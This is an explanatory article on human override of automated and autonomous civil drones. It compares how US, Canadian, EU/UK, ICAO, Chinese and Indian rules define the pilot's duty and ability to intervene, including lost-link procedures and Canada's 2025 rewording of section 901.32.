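# Human override of autonomous drones: what the rules require and why "control" is hard to define

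## How autonomous drones fly and where a person can step in

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, flies with no pilot on board. Most civil drones are small. The main US drone rule covers those weighing less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms), including whatever they carry. On an ordinary working flight, software does much or all of the steering, following a route planned by a person or another program. Under most current rules, a remote pilot who flies or supervises the drone from the ground is still responsible for the flight and must usually be able to step in.

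In automated flight, software steers the drone along a plan that a person can still change. An intervention is any human action during flight that changes what the drone does, and an override is an intervention that takes precedence over what the software is doing at that moment. In everyday speech and many manuals, "autonomous" describes any drone that flies itself, but EU and UK drone law reserves the word for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Many drones that newspapers call autonomous are therefore only automated in the legal sense.

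### The parts of a drone system

*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (Small UAS)* (2021), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the "system" as the aircraft plus the communication links and control components it needs to fly safely.

The central component on board is the autopilot, which is flight software running on a small dedicated computer. *Basic Concepts*, the introductory manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, lists four sensors as the minimum: a gyroscope to measure rotation, an accelerometer to measure acceleration, a magnetometer to serve as a compass, and a barometer to measure height from air pressure. Many times a second, the software uses their readings to estimate the drone's tilt, heading and height, then adjusts the speed of each motor. Every automatic mode also needs a global position, usually from satellite navigation.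 A drone that loses that signal may still keep itself level, but it can no longer follow a route on a map.

The remote pilot plans, monitors and changes the flight from a ground control station, which may be a laptop, a tablet or a room full of screens. A radio or network connection called the command link carries instructions to the aircraft and flight data back to the station.

On a mapping flight over a farm, the remote pilot marks out the field on a screen, and the software turns the outline into waypoints, positions the drone must pass through in order. The control station sends this plan to the autopilot. According to FAA guidance, the control inputs after take-off come from components on board instead of the station. The pilot then uses the command link to supervise, and the drone can fly without it for a while. If the link breaks (a "lost link"), the aircraft continues its mission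 or returns home to land, following a procedure that somebody chose before the flight.

A delivery flight works in much the same way, with even less human input. *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, from Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes one. With nobody steering at any point, the drone climbs vertically to about 150 feet, cruises at up to 60 miles per hour, descends to hover at about 25 feet, lowers the package on a tether, releases it and flies back to its charging pad.

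### Steering, commanding and watching

One way for a person to take part in such a flight is manual control, which means steering the aircraft continuously by hand, for example with joysticks. In some of PX4's manual modes, the autopilot holds the drone's position against the wind and keeps it from flipping over, while others leave the pilot free to do acrobatics. So "manual" means that a person chooses the direction of flight, however much the autopilot helps. A dedicated radio transmitter has little delay, and PX4 recommends it for racing and for testing a new design. A joystick that plugs into the ground station is cheaper, but its signals share the ordinary data channel and arrive later. In PX4's automatic modes, a drone can fly whole missions without either device.

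When a pilot gives a high-level command, the pilot picks the manoeuvre and the autopilot works out the motor speeds, the turn and the rate of descent. The FAA's guidance lists these commands for automated flights: climb, descend, land now, go to a new waypoint, enter an orbit and return home.

Some remote pilots spend most of their working day monitoring flights. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, a company post, Mark Blanks describes how Wing's pilots oversee many flights at once, sometimes in another state, from an office in Palo Alto or near Dallas. They have no joystick and no live picture from any drone's camera. They follow the progress of the flights, the weather, other air traffic and the health of the system, and they respond to alerts. If a drone needs handling, for example because it sits badly on its charging pad, a ground worker in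 that area goes out to it. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows how far the job has moved from standing outside and watching the sky.

Writers on automation use three phrases for these arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the process cannot continue until a person steers or approves the next step. With a *human on the loop*, the software runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the software runs by itself and either nobody is watching or nobody can intervene.

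The phrases are handy and also rather blunt, because they invite people to pin one label on a whole aircraft. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which offers the industry a common vocabulary, takes the view that designers automate particular tasks and never the aircraft as such. Its authors find "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term to build requirements on. For each task they ask whether the automation can do it, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot could do it instead. The answers give four categories, which fit the loop phrases only roughly:

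| FAA category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor? | Can the pilot do the task? | Nearest loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes | In the loop |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | On the loop |
| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No | Yes | Out of the loop, with a way back in |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No | Out of the loop for good |

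The term "out of the loop" covers two different situations, shown in the last two rows. A pilot who has stopped watching a task can return to it if an alert sounds, but a pilot with no controls for that task cannot. The FAA therefore requires autonomous automation to behave correctly in every condition it could meet.

During a single delivery flight, a person may be in the loop for the launch, if someone has to approve it, and on the loop while the drone cruises. They are out of the loop for balancing the motors, which no human could do by hand.

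### One override, step by step

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an ordinary override by Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot for Flytrex, which delivers goods by drone around Dallas. At busy times he monitors up to ten aircraft. Once, when the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, he intervened and brought it back safely.

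When the wind rises, the autopilot immediately begins to correct for it by tilting the aircraft and changing the motor speeds. These corrections are useful, but they can also let trouble build for some time before anything looks wrong from the ground.

Next the person has to learn of it. A pilot indoors depends on what the station shows. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which lets Wing depart from one of the standard rules, requires the station to display each drone's altitude, position, direction, ground speed and distance in real time, along with its battery condition and the strength of its command and navigation signals. The station must also alert the pilot, by sound or on screen, to degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion, or a drone that crosses its geofence, the virtual boundary around the permitted area. Neither list includes wind, so a pilot would have to infer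 a gust from a drop in ground speed or a drift off course, or notice it on a weather feed like those Wing's pilots also monitor.

The person then decides whether to intervene and, if so, how. Seconds after take-off, returning is easy because the launch site is right below. Halfway through the trip, returning could mean a long flight into the wind, and landing immediately could put the drone on a road.

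The pilot selects the aircraft and gives the command. With ten drones on the screen, the pilot may select the wrong one. The command then travels over the link, with a delay that depends on the equipment and the route.

Finally, the aircraft has to respond. The autopilot drops the old plan and starts the new manoeuvre, and the aircraft's physics limits how quickly it can carry it out. A drone with several upward-facing rotors can brake and hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle when told to hold position. At Wing's top cruising speed of 60 miles per hour, a drone travels 88 feet (27 metres) every second, including while the pilot is reading the alert. Takeover time runs from the event or alert to the moment the pilot's action takes effect, so a fast radio link helps little if the pilot notices late.

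Wing's drones can abandon a delivery and fly back, or make a contingency landing, without any instruction from a person, so an early return isn't always an override. On a map, the track of such a flight might look exactly like Wischnewsky's. Anyone who counts overrides to judge how much a fleet depends on its pilots has to know which returns a person started.

### Duty, means and ability

Saying that someone "controls" a drone can mean any of three things. The person may have the legal duty to control it, meaning the law holds them responsible for the flight. They may have the technical means, which are working controls and a working link to the drone. Or they may have the practical ability, which is enough attention, skill and time to use controls well. These usually go together, but not always.

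Suppose a certificated remote pilot lets a beginner fly a camera drone in a park, then walks off to take a phone call. The drone drifts towards a power line. The remote pilot is responsible for the flight but has not seen the drift and cannot reach the controller. The beginner has the controller but freezes. A professional drone pilot watching from a bench, a stranger to both, sees the power line and knows which way to push the stick, but has no controller and no responsibility for the flight. The drone hits the line. Responsibility, access to the controller and knowledge of what to do are each a kind of control, and each person has only one of them.

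In the US, the remote pilot is "the final authority" for the flight. When an uncertificated person is flying, the FAA requires the remote pilot to supervise directly and be able to take immediate, direct control, which in effect rules out intervening by phone. The person responsible for the flight must therefore also have the means to control it. It is harder to write a rule ensuring that the pilot is able to use those means well, as Wing's waiver shows. US rules normally allow a remote pilot to operate one small drone at a time, but between May and August 2025 the FAA let a single Wing pilot operate up to 50 and made that pilot responsible for "adequate simultaneous control" of all of them. Displays and alerts provide the means. To address ability, the FAA required training in abnormal procedures and a demonstration of flight skills.

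That is sensible, but a pilot can pass every part of it and still be unable to deal with six drones in trouble at once. The FAA does not seem to have relied on the pilot alone. It confined the flights to areas closed to the public, kept them below 200 feet unless Wing notified other airspace users, and required each drone to have a separate flight termination system, which ends the flight if the command system fails.

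### In sight and beyond it

The park example assumes that everyone could see the drone. By law, a drone pilot must typically be able to see the aircraft at all times (FAA, 2024), a condition known as visual line of sight. Flying when the person responsible cannot see the aircraft directly is called beyond visual line of sight, or BVLOS.

Seeing the drone helps a pilot override it because the pilot gets information that does not pass through the command link. The pilot may notice that the drone is not where the screen shows it, or that a helicopter is coming. When the drone is beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot relies on the link both to learn of a problem and to respond to it, so a single failure can prevent both. The FAA's guidance still assumes that pilots can see the drone, even during handovers. One remote pilot may pass control to another only if both can keep the drone in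 view.

Most of the commercial interest, however, is in BVLOS flight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, names emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as the fields that routine BVLOS flight could transform. Operators use data in place of the pilot's eyes. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, with the companies sharing flight data to keep their drones apart.

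So far the United States has mostly permitted such flights case by case. A general rule, Part 108, would change that, but it was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA published the draft on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which has been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July. Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, remains in force.

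### Who makes the rules

The FAA writes and enforces the rules for US civil aircraft, and its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) lists issuing the BVLOS rule as a goal. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the drone rules that the European Commission adopts for the EU. Its public guidance, *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, treats the pilot's power to take control in unforeseen events as essential to automatic flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates drones under rules that the UK took over from the EU and has since amended. Transport Canada, a federal department, writes and enforces Canada's aviation regulations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for international flight that its member states put into their own law. The FAA plans to work with ICAO on drones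 over the high seas, where no state owns the airspace.

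## How drone rules word the duty to intervene

Aviation regulators broadly agree that somebody should be able to step in during an ordinary drone flight, but they write this into law in different ways. Some forbid pilots to fly a drone that nobody can override. Others treat flight without an override as a type of operation and decide where to allow it. A few laws make the override part of the definition of the drone or the pilot. The wording can determine whether anyone has broken the law when a drone flies on and nobody can stop it.

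Canada makes a good starting point, because it rewrote its rule in 2025 and both versions are a single sentence.

### Canada before and after April 2025

Section 901.32 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) barred pilots from operating an "autonomous" drone system or any other system for which they were "unable to take immediate control of the aircraft". Section 901.32 of the *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) bars only a system "not designed to allow pilot intervention in the management of a flight". The new wording took effect on 1 April 2025 and was still in force in June 2026.

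Canada's 2025 amendment dropped a test of the pilot but kept an existing test of the machine. The original rules, published in the Canada Gazette as *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations (Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems)* (2019), defined "autonomous" in exactly the words that now stand in section 901.32. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) repealed that definition and moved its words into the ban. Canada therefore outlaws the same machines as before, but it no longer has the catch-all clause covering any other drone whose pilot could not take control at once.

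Suppose a surveyor sends a drone along a planned route over a quarry, leaves the tablet on a truck and walks to the far side of the site. The drone has joysticks and a return button. Before April 2025, the surveyor would have broken section 901.32 by walking out of reach of the controls. Today the surveyor complies with it even out of reach of the controls, because the system is designed to allow a pilot to intervene.

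Under the old clause, an inspector had to find out what the pilot could have done at a particular moment, which depended on where the controls were and whether the link worked. Now the inspector will usually be able to check compliance in the operating manual. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also means that a pilot who buys a compliant drone has satisfied the rule for every flight.

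The other wording changes loosen the rule further. "Control of the aircraft" suggests steering, while "intervention in the management of a flight" easily covers a command such as "land now". Without the word "immediate", a drone that accepts new instructions only at its next waypoint would seem to comply, even if that waypoint is two minutes away.

The surveyor may still be in breach of other sections, because the words removed from section 901.32 remain elsewhere. A pilot must "immediately cease operations" if the flight endangers aviation safety or any person, or is likely to. If a drone is no longer under the pilot's control and is about to enter controlled airspace, the pilot must make sure that air traffic services are told immediately. In ordinary flights, the pilot or a trained observer must keep the drone in visual line of sight, which the 2025 amendment defines as visual contact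 good enough to "maintain control of the aircraft", among other things.

None of these provisions fully replaces the old clause. The surveyor could argue that the definition concerns eyesight, and that a person can see a drone clearly from across a quarry while the tablet is out of reach. The duty to stop flying is harder to avoid, since nobody can stop a flight at once without some means of doing so. But that duty starts only when danger exists or is likely, whereas the immediate-control clause applied from take-off.

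Even the reference to maintaining control does not apply to BVLOS flights, because the line-of-sight requirement does not cover them. Since 4 November 2025, Canadian pilots who hold a new certificate have been able to make such flights routinely over thinly populated land, without applying for approval each time. Transport Canada's safeguards for these flights are mostly technical and training requirements. Its Standard 922 includes targets for keeping a drone connected to its control station, manufacturers declare that their drones meet the standard, and pilots must pass a flight review that covers contingency procedures. Section 901.32 does not place a general duty on these pilots to be at the controls.

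The ban in section 901.32 covered drones from 250 grams to 25 kilograms in 2019, and it now goes up to 150 kilograms. Drones under 250 grams remain outside it, so a 200-gram toy with no controls at all would fall only under the general prohibition on reckless or negligent flying. Several neighbouring rules, such as the limit on how many drones one pilot may fly, allow a pilot to apply for a special certificate to go beyond them, but section 901.32 does not. The 2019 rules set a modest maximum penalty of 1,000 Canadian dollars for an individual and 5,000 for a company, the same as for flying without the operating manual to hand.

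### A change without a stated reason

Transport Canada did not explain why it removed the word "immediate" from the safety rule in section 901.32. The proposed *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2023) did not mention the section in its description of the changes. The impact statement published with the final text in 2025 covers costs, fees, training, weather limits and medical fitness, but gives no reason for the new wording.

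The consultation does not explain the change. The government received 352 comments from 137 organisations and individuals. Its summary of the comments on operating rules lists concerns about distance from clouds, population density, what counts as a "structure" and how far to stay from aerodromes. Nobody appears to have asked for, or objected to, a change in the duty to take control. The 2025 statement mentions "non-substantive" edits made after the 2023 proposal to improve clarity, but does not list them. If the edit to section 901.32 was among them, officials believed they were clarifying a definition without changing anything important.

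Another possible reason, though this is a guess, is that the old clause was hard to reconcile with routine BVLOS flights and with flying several drones at once. Read strictly, it put a pilot in breach whenever the command link dropped, since a pilot without a link cannot take immediate control. In routine BVLOS flights, which the government was about to permit, the link is the pilot's only connection to the drone. The 2025 rules also let one pilot operate up to five drones from a single control station while they remain in sight, and a pilot steering one by hand cannot steer the other four at the same time.

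The dates are weak evidence against this guess. The new section 901.32 took effect in April 2025, and the BVLOS permissions only in November. If the drafters had rewritten the section mainly to accommodate BVLOS flights, they could have put it in the later batch with the other BVLOS provisions.

### How the EU sorts flights

Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which contains the EU's operating rules for drones, defines an autonomous operation in Article 2(17) as one in which the unmanned aircraft operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene. The definition does not itself prohibit such operations, and their legal consequences come from other provisions.

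The main consequence, according to EASA's public answer on autonomous and automatic drones, is that autonomous drones may not fly in the EU's *open* category, which is for low-risk flights that need no prior approval. They may fly only in the *specific* category, where an operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the *certified* category, which is for the riskiest flights and has rules close to those for crewed aircraft. Automatic drones may fly in all three. EASA's reason is that autonomous drones need a level of technical verification that the open category's system cannot provide, whereas in the specific category an authority can match the checks to the risk.

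A company that wants to fly drones with no possibility of human intervention can apply for permission in the EU, but Canada prohibits such flights outright.

Two other EU provisions state the duty to intervene as a positive requirement. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, defines the remote pilot of a drone that flies automatically as the person who monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". In the open category, Regulation 2019/947 requires the remote pilot to be able to maintain control of the aircraft throughout the flight, except after a lost link or when flying a free-flight model, which has no controls by design.

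During automatic flight, a remote pilot is defined as someone who can intervene at any time, while Article 2(17) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Taken literally, a drone in an autonomous operation has no remote pilot, because the person watching it cannot intervene. The rules for the specific category seem to account for this. The operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, ensure that its own procedures properly allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks, which moves the duty from a person to an organisation.

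Canada's old clause and the EU's open-category rule both tested the pilot's ability to control the aircraft. The EU wrote an exception for a lost link into its rule, whereas Canada left that case to the enforcement officer's common sense.

### One drone, two definitions

EASA's public answer describes an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. This description does not match Article 2(17), which concerns what the pilot can do rather than what the drone can do. The same aircraft can easily be autonomous under one definition but not the other.

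Suppose a delivery drone can detect wires and birds, replan its route around them, and pick its own landing place if a motor weakens. A remote pilot watches the flight, ready to use a working "land now" command at the control station. The flight is not an autonomous operation under Article 2(17), because the pilot is able to intervene, but the drone is autonomous under EASA's description, because it could manage safely without the pilot.

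On Tuesday the company flies the same drone on the same route with the control station switched off, which makes the flight an autonomous operation under Article 2(17). The drone's classification under EASA's description is the same as on Monday, because its capabilities haven't changed.

A flight by a foam aeroplane that follows six waypoints, detects nothing and has no radio is an autonomous operation under Article 2(17), because nobody can intervene. The aeroplane itself is not autonomous under EASA's description, because it could not cope with a gust or a crane. It does not fit EASA's description of an automatic drone either, because no pilot can take control of it.

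The difference between EASA's answer and the regulation matters in practice only for Monday's flight. If the drone is light enough and the flight simple enough for the open category, a company relying on EASA's answer would conclude that its drone is autonomous and must stay out of that category. A company relying on the regulation would conclude that the flight is not an autonomous operation and may go ahead, provided it meets the other conditions. The second company has the better argument, because the regulation is binding and EASA's public answer, last updated in October 2020, is only explanatory.

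EASA's reasoning about verification also supports that reading. When a flight depends on software alone, an authority needs strong proof that the software can handle an emergency. On Monday, a pilot is watching and has a working command, so the flight does not depend on the software alone.

The two texts are easier to reconcile if EASA's description is read as describing a drone that an authority would accept for autonomous operation. Article 2(17) then identifies the flights in which nobody can step in, and EASA describes how capable a drone must be before anyone should allow such a flight. On this reading, the foam aeroplane would need an authorisation but would not get one. The two definitions of "autonomous" still differ, so people who use the word in a contract or press release should make clear which one they mean.

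Canada had a similar split before 2025. In its *Aeronautical Information Manual*, Transport Canada (2024) explained the old section 901.32 by contrasting automated and autonomous software. An automated system is deterministic, meaning it follows pre-set rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs, as when a drone follows a plotted route while the pilot monitors. An autonomous system is goal-based and may reach its goal by a path that is hard to predict. The department added that such a drone "operates without pilot intervention" and may, by design, have "no mechanism" for it.

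The regulation defines an autonomous drone as one that lacks a mechanism for intervention, but the manual's "may" means that an autonomous drone might or might not have one. A drone that plots its own way round a tree but obeys a stop command would therefore count as autonomous under the manual's contrast but not under the regulation.

The manual also summarised the prohibition as applying to autonomous drones of which the pilot cannot take immediate control, leaving out the words "or any other". Under that summary, the surveyor at the quarry would not have broken the rule even in 2024, because the drone was automated rather than autonomous. If officials read the rule this way, they would have thought that removing the immediate-control clause in 2025 changed less than it did.

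One problem is that "intervene" and "autonomous" apply to a whole flight, while a pilot may be able to change only some parts of it. The FAA prefers to classify tasks, and suggests breaking a broad task such as navigation into smaller ones before deciding what the pilot must be able to do. On the delivery flight, for example, a pilot might be able to send the drone home but not change how it avoids a bird on the way. Neither Article 2(17) nor Canada's section 901.32 specifies how much of the flight the pilot must be able to change.

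### When the link breaks

Article 2(17) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene. Read literally, this awkwardly covers an ordinary drone that flies itself home after its command link fails. The open category excludes autonomous operations, so every hobbyist whose drone has done this would have made an excluded flight.

The UK kept the EU definition of autonomous operation after leaving the bloc. Under the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a pre-programmed emergency procedure does not make a flight autonomous. The CAA gives the example of an automatic return home after the link is lost. It also warns against confusing autonomous with automatic or automated operation.

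This result is sensible, although the CAA gives no argument for it. The reasoning is probably that the operator planned to fly with a pilot who could intervene, and losing the link was an accident it had prepared for. On that view, an operation is autonomous if it is planned so that the pilot cannot intervene.

Some cases are still uncertain. Suppose an inspection company plans a flight through a valley where it knows the link will fail for four minutes, and programs the drone to carry on regardless. This is hard to call an emergency procedure, because the gap is foreseeable and the drone continues its ordinary job. The flight looks autonomous under Article 2(17) for those four minutes. Neither the definition nor the CAA's guidance covers whether four minutes of a forty-minute flight make the whole operation autonomous, so a cautious company would ask the regulator before flying.

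Other European aviation bodies have used the word in the opposite sense. *RPAS Pilot-in-Command*, a page on the remote pilot's responsibilities, quotes specifications from Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management. In normal operation, the pilot should oversee the flight, however much of the mission is pre-programmed, and "should at all times be able to intervene in the management of its flight". If the control link fails completely, a back-up mode should let the aircraft "revert to autonomous flight" designed to keep other airspace users safe.

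So Eurocontrol counts a drone flying itself after a lost link as autonomous flight, but the CAA does not count it as an autonomous operation. The two bodies differ over the label, not over what the drone should do, but the label has legal effects in the UK because the category rules depend on it. The meaning of "autonomous" in an accident report or technical specification therefore depends on which body's vocabulary the writer is using.

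### ICAO, China and India

Canada's phrase "pilot intervention in the management of a flight" resembles wording in ICAO's 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft, which defines an autonomous *aircraft* as one that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight. Canada's definition is nearly identical, but uses "not designed to allow" instead of "does not allow". The resemblance suggests that Canada had added a stricter clause to the international wording, and that the 2025 amendment removed it.

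ICAO's circular also defines an autonomous *operation* as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft operates without pilot intervention in the management of the flight. The definition depends on whether the pilot intervenes, not on whether the pilot is able to. Read literally, it makes a mapping flight autonomous if the pilot never needs to touch anything, but not if the pilot presses "return home". Transport Canada's manual had the same gap when it described an autonomous drone as one that operates without intervention. The EU wording avoids this problem by referring to the pilot's ability to intervene, so a pilot who watches attentively and does nothing still counts as having an override.

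ICAO's definitions become drone law in a country only when that country adopts them. They influence rules through shared vocabulary and through guidance such as ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written over three years with regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic services. The manual is meant to support routine drone flights alongside crewed aircraft without increasing the risks to crewed aircraft.

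China instead makes human override part of the legal definition of its smaller drone classes. Its Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, in force since January 2024, classify drones mainly by weight and performance. But to count as micro, light or small, classes that together go up to 25 kilograms, a drone must also allow a person to intervene and control it at any time throughout the flight.

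China's medium class includes any drone of up to 150 kilograms that does not belong to a smaller class. A three-kilogram drone that nobody can override does not qualify as light or small, so on a literal reading it is a medium drone and needs official airworthiness approval. The result is roughly the same as in the EU, where a drone without an override is not illegal as such but cannot fly under the easier rules. China's time condition is also stricter than the one in Canada's present text, because "at any time throughout the flight" excludes a drone that accepts commands only at waypoints.

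India's Drone Rules, as adopted in 2021, define an autonomous system as one that does not *require* pilot intervention in the management of flight, whereas ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not *allow* it. Very few civil drones on sale block all pilot commands, so ICAO's definition covers hardly any of them. Many drones can complete a planned mission without help, so India's definition, read literally, could cover a large share of the drones now in use. India's definition is close to EASA's description, except that EASA's also requires the drone to cope safely with the unexpected.

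"Immediate" has not vanished from drone law altogether. It survives in Part 107, in the US rule on supervising beginners.

### The wordings side by side

Several of these texts are definitions and impose no duty by themselves. They matter because other provisions ban, permit or restrict the flights or drones they describe.

| Text | Who bears the duty | Verb | Time word | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
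| Canada, section 901.32, 2019 to March 2025 | The pilot | "take control" | "immediate" | The pilot's ability, and separately the design of autonomous systems |
| Canada, section 901.32, since April 2025 | The pilot, who must not fly a system without the feature | "allow" intervention | None | The design of the drone system |
| EU and UK, Article 2(17) | Nobody directly (a definition) | "intervene" | None | The operation |
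| EU, definition of a remote pilot | The remote pilot | "intervene and change the course" | "at any time" | The person |
| EU, open category | The remote pilot | "maintain control" | Throughout the flight, except after a lost link | The person |
| EASA's public answer, on automatic drones | The remote pilot | "take control" and "intervene" | None | The drone's capability |
| Eurocontrol's specifications | The pilot-in-command | "intervene" | "at all times" | The person |
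| ICAO, autonomous aircraft | Nobody directly (a definition) | "allow" intervention | None | The aircraft |
| ICAO, autonomous operation | Nobody directly (a definition) | Operate "without" intervention | None | The operation |
| China, micro, light and small classes | Nobody directly (a definition) | Intervene and control | At any time throughout the flight | The aircraft |
| India, Drone Rules 2021 | Nobody directly (a definition) | "require" intervention | None | The drone system |

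## Which actions count as taking control

A pilot who takes over with the joysticks has plainly taken control. It is less clear whether pressing "return home", ordering the drone down to 50 feet or cutting its motors counts, and most laws that use words such as "intervene" or "control" do not address these cases. The US texts are unusually specific. The FAA's guidance on Part 107, the rule for small drones, describes actions that are sufficient, which depend on whether the pilot is taking over from a person or from software. For BVLOS flights, the FAA has proposed Part 108, which would accept simple commands but not joysticks.

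### Taking over from another person

Part 107 lets somebody without a pilot certificate fly a drone if a remote pilot supervises directly and can take "immediate, direct control". The FAA explains in paragraph 5.2.2 of its 2021 guidance that the remote pilot must be able to deal quickly with any hazard, and describes some ways to meet the requirement. One is a "buddy box", a pair of linked controllers in which the remote pilot's overrides the other person's. If there is only one controller, the remote pilot can stand close enough to take it from them. The remote pilot can also use an automation system that immediately puts the drone into a pre-programmed "safe" mode, such as a hover, a holding pattern or a return home.

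A pilot who engages the safe mode stops the beginner from flying, but the autopilot then flies the drone. The FAA therefore counts a single command to the autopilot as "direct control", although most people would take the phrase to mean steering the drone by hand. "Immediate" is just as loose, because it describes how soon the pilot can engage the mode. A drone that has been told to return home may take several minutes to get there.

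Counting a hover as taking control makes sense if the danger comes from a beginner who pushes the stick the wrong way or freezes. A hover corrects either mistake immediately, and a nervous supervisor cannot make things worse by overcorrecting. It helps much less when the danger comes from outside, such as another aircraft.

A buddy box is better than grabbing the controller, because the pilot can follow the flight with thumbs already on the sticks. A pilot who grabs the controller takes over a drone in mid-manoeuvre, at whatever speed and in whatever direction the beginner set. The remote pilot who walked off across the park to take a phone call could do neither. A safe-mode button on the phone would have let the pilot stop the drift, but only after noticing it, and the pilot would still have been breaking the rule on direct supervision.

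These examples are not binding. The FAA states at the front of the guidance that the document lacks the force of law and changes no regulatory requirement. A court could decide that a hover was not "direct control" in an accident where hovering did not help. Still, an operator who had followed the guidance would have a reasonable answer for FAA inspectors.

### Redirecting a drone that flies itself

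In automated flight, where there is no beginner to take over from, paragraph 5.2.3 requires the pilot to be able to change the drone's route or altitude, or order it to land immediately. The pilot may do this by hand or through the six high-level commands the guidance lists, from "climb" to "return home". Any of the six is acceptable for avoiding a hazard or giving way to another aircraft.

A remote pilot can fly a commercial mission under Part 107 with a laptop and no joystick. Canada removed the word "immediate" from its rule in 2025, and the current rule would probably allow this too.

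The number of commands a pilot needs depends on where the drone is. The requirement lists landing immediately as an alternative to changing the route or altitude, so on its own it would allow a drone with only a landing button. But the pilot must also be able to direct the drone so that the flight complies with the rest of Part 107, which restricts flying over people who are not taking part and have no shelter. A landing button might be enough over an empty field, but near a path full of walkers the pilot may need to move the drone sideways before landing it.

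The word "immediately" applies only to the landing, and the paragraph does not specify how soon a new route or altitude must take effect.

### Why the FAA allowed autonomous flight

The decision to accept commands goes back to the final version of Part 107. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) contains the rule and a long preamble, in which the agency explains its choices and answers public comments. The draft had drawn more than 4,600 comments, several of which concerned autonomous flight.

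The FAA's 2016 definition of an "autonomous operation" is almost word for word the definition of an "automated operation" in its 2021 guidance. In both, the drone follows a programmed plan and the pilot can still step in. EU law uses "autonomous operation" for one in which the pilot cannot step in, which the FAA did not allow.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, generally opposed autonomous flight by small drones. The US Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association opposed it unless the operator could take control immediately and redirect the drone. The Air Medical Operators Association doubted that automated drones could keep clear of crewed aircraft, and wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone relied on anti-collision technology to do this.

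Other commenters thought software often flew more safely than a human pilot. One member of the public pointed out that a computer can make hundreds of corrections a second, so flying by hand is sometimes more dangerous. The Property Drone Consortium asked the FAA to allow flights on which the pilot never needs to intervene, as long as the pilot always could.

The FAA took a position close to that last one. It accepted that autonomous flight was useful for agriculture, aerial photography, and search and rescue, and that allowing it would encourage innovation. But it found too little data to show that a drone's equipment could detect nearby aircraft well enough to replace a human pilot's eyes. Without human input, a drone might fail to give way to an aircraft that entered the area. The FAA therefore allowed autonomous flight only if the remote pilot could direct the drone to comply with Part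 107, and it singled out the duties to give way to other aircraft and to stay away from people below.

On this argument, the pilot is there to notice things that the drone cannot, not to hold it steadier or follow the route more accurately, so a command is enough. To give way to a light aircraft, the pilot has to know that it is coming, and can then get the drone out of its path by commanding it to descend.

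The FAA's reasoning also makes the need for a human pilot depend on the state of the equipment. The FAA wrote that sense-and-avoid equipment might one day help the pilot avoid hazards, but that the data did not yet justify relying on it instead of the pilot. If data showed that the equipment was reliable enough, this reason for keeping a person in charge would weaken. Other reasons would remain, such as a possible fault in the drone itself, but the preamble does not base the requirement on them.

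The FAA was reluctant to let any device override the pilot's decisions. It rejected some commenters' request for a compulsory geofence on every drone, mainly because no design standards existed and somebody would have to keep a database of restricted airspace up to date. It added that a compulsory geofence would need an override. Air traffic control may allow a drone to enter restricted airspace, and Part 107 lets a pilot depart from its limits in an in-flight emergency. A pilot who could not switch off the geofence might be unable to act safely.

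The FAA also turned down automatic triggers. The commenter NetMoby suggested that if a drone's command link stayed too weak for more than 15 seconds, the drone should count as out of control and fly home. The FAA left that choice to the remote pilot. Under section 107.19, the remote pilot has final authority for the flight and must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control fails for any reason, but can decide how to do so.

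### A proposed rule without pilots

Part 108 would remove much of that discretion. The FAA (2025) proposed it in August 2025 as performance-based rules for low-altitude BVLOS flights, covering package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes passages from the preamble in its long explanation of the rules. Under the proposal, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), and the FAA would stop granting waivers for BVLOS flight under Part 107.

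Under the FAA's proposal, nobody would need a pilot certificate. The company that operates the drones would be responsible for their safety and for the competence of its staff, which the FAA calls a "corporate responsibility model". The EU takes a similar approach to autonomous operations.

Each company, except in recreational flying, would appoint an operations supervisor who is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all its drones. Part 107 describes the remote pilot in nearly the same words. But that pilot is at the flight and must be able to redirect the drone, whereas the supervisor runs a whole programme and need not personally handle any aircraft. The company would judge whether the supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise.

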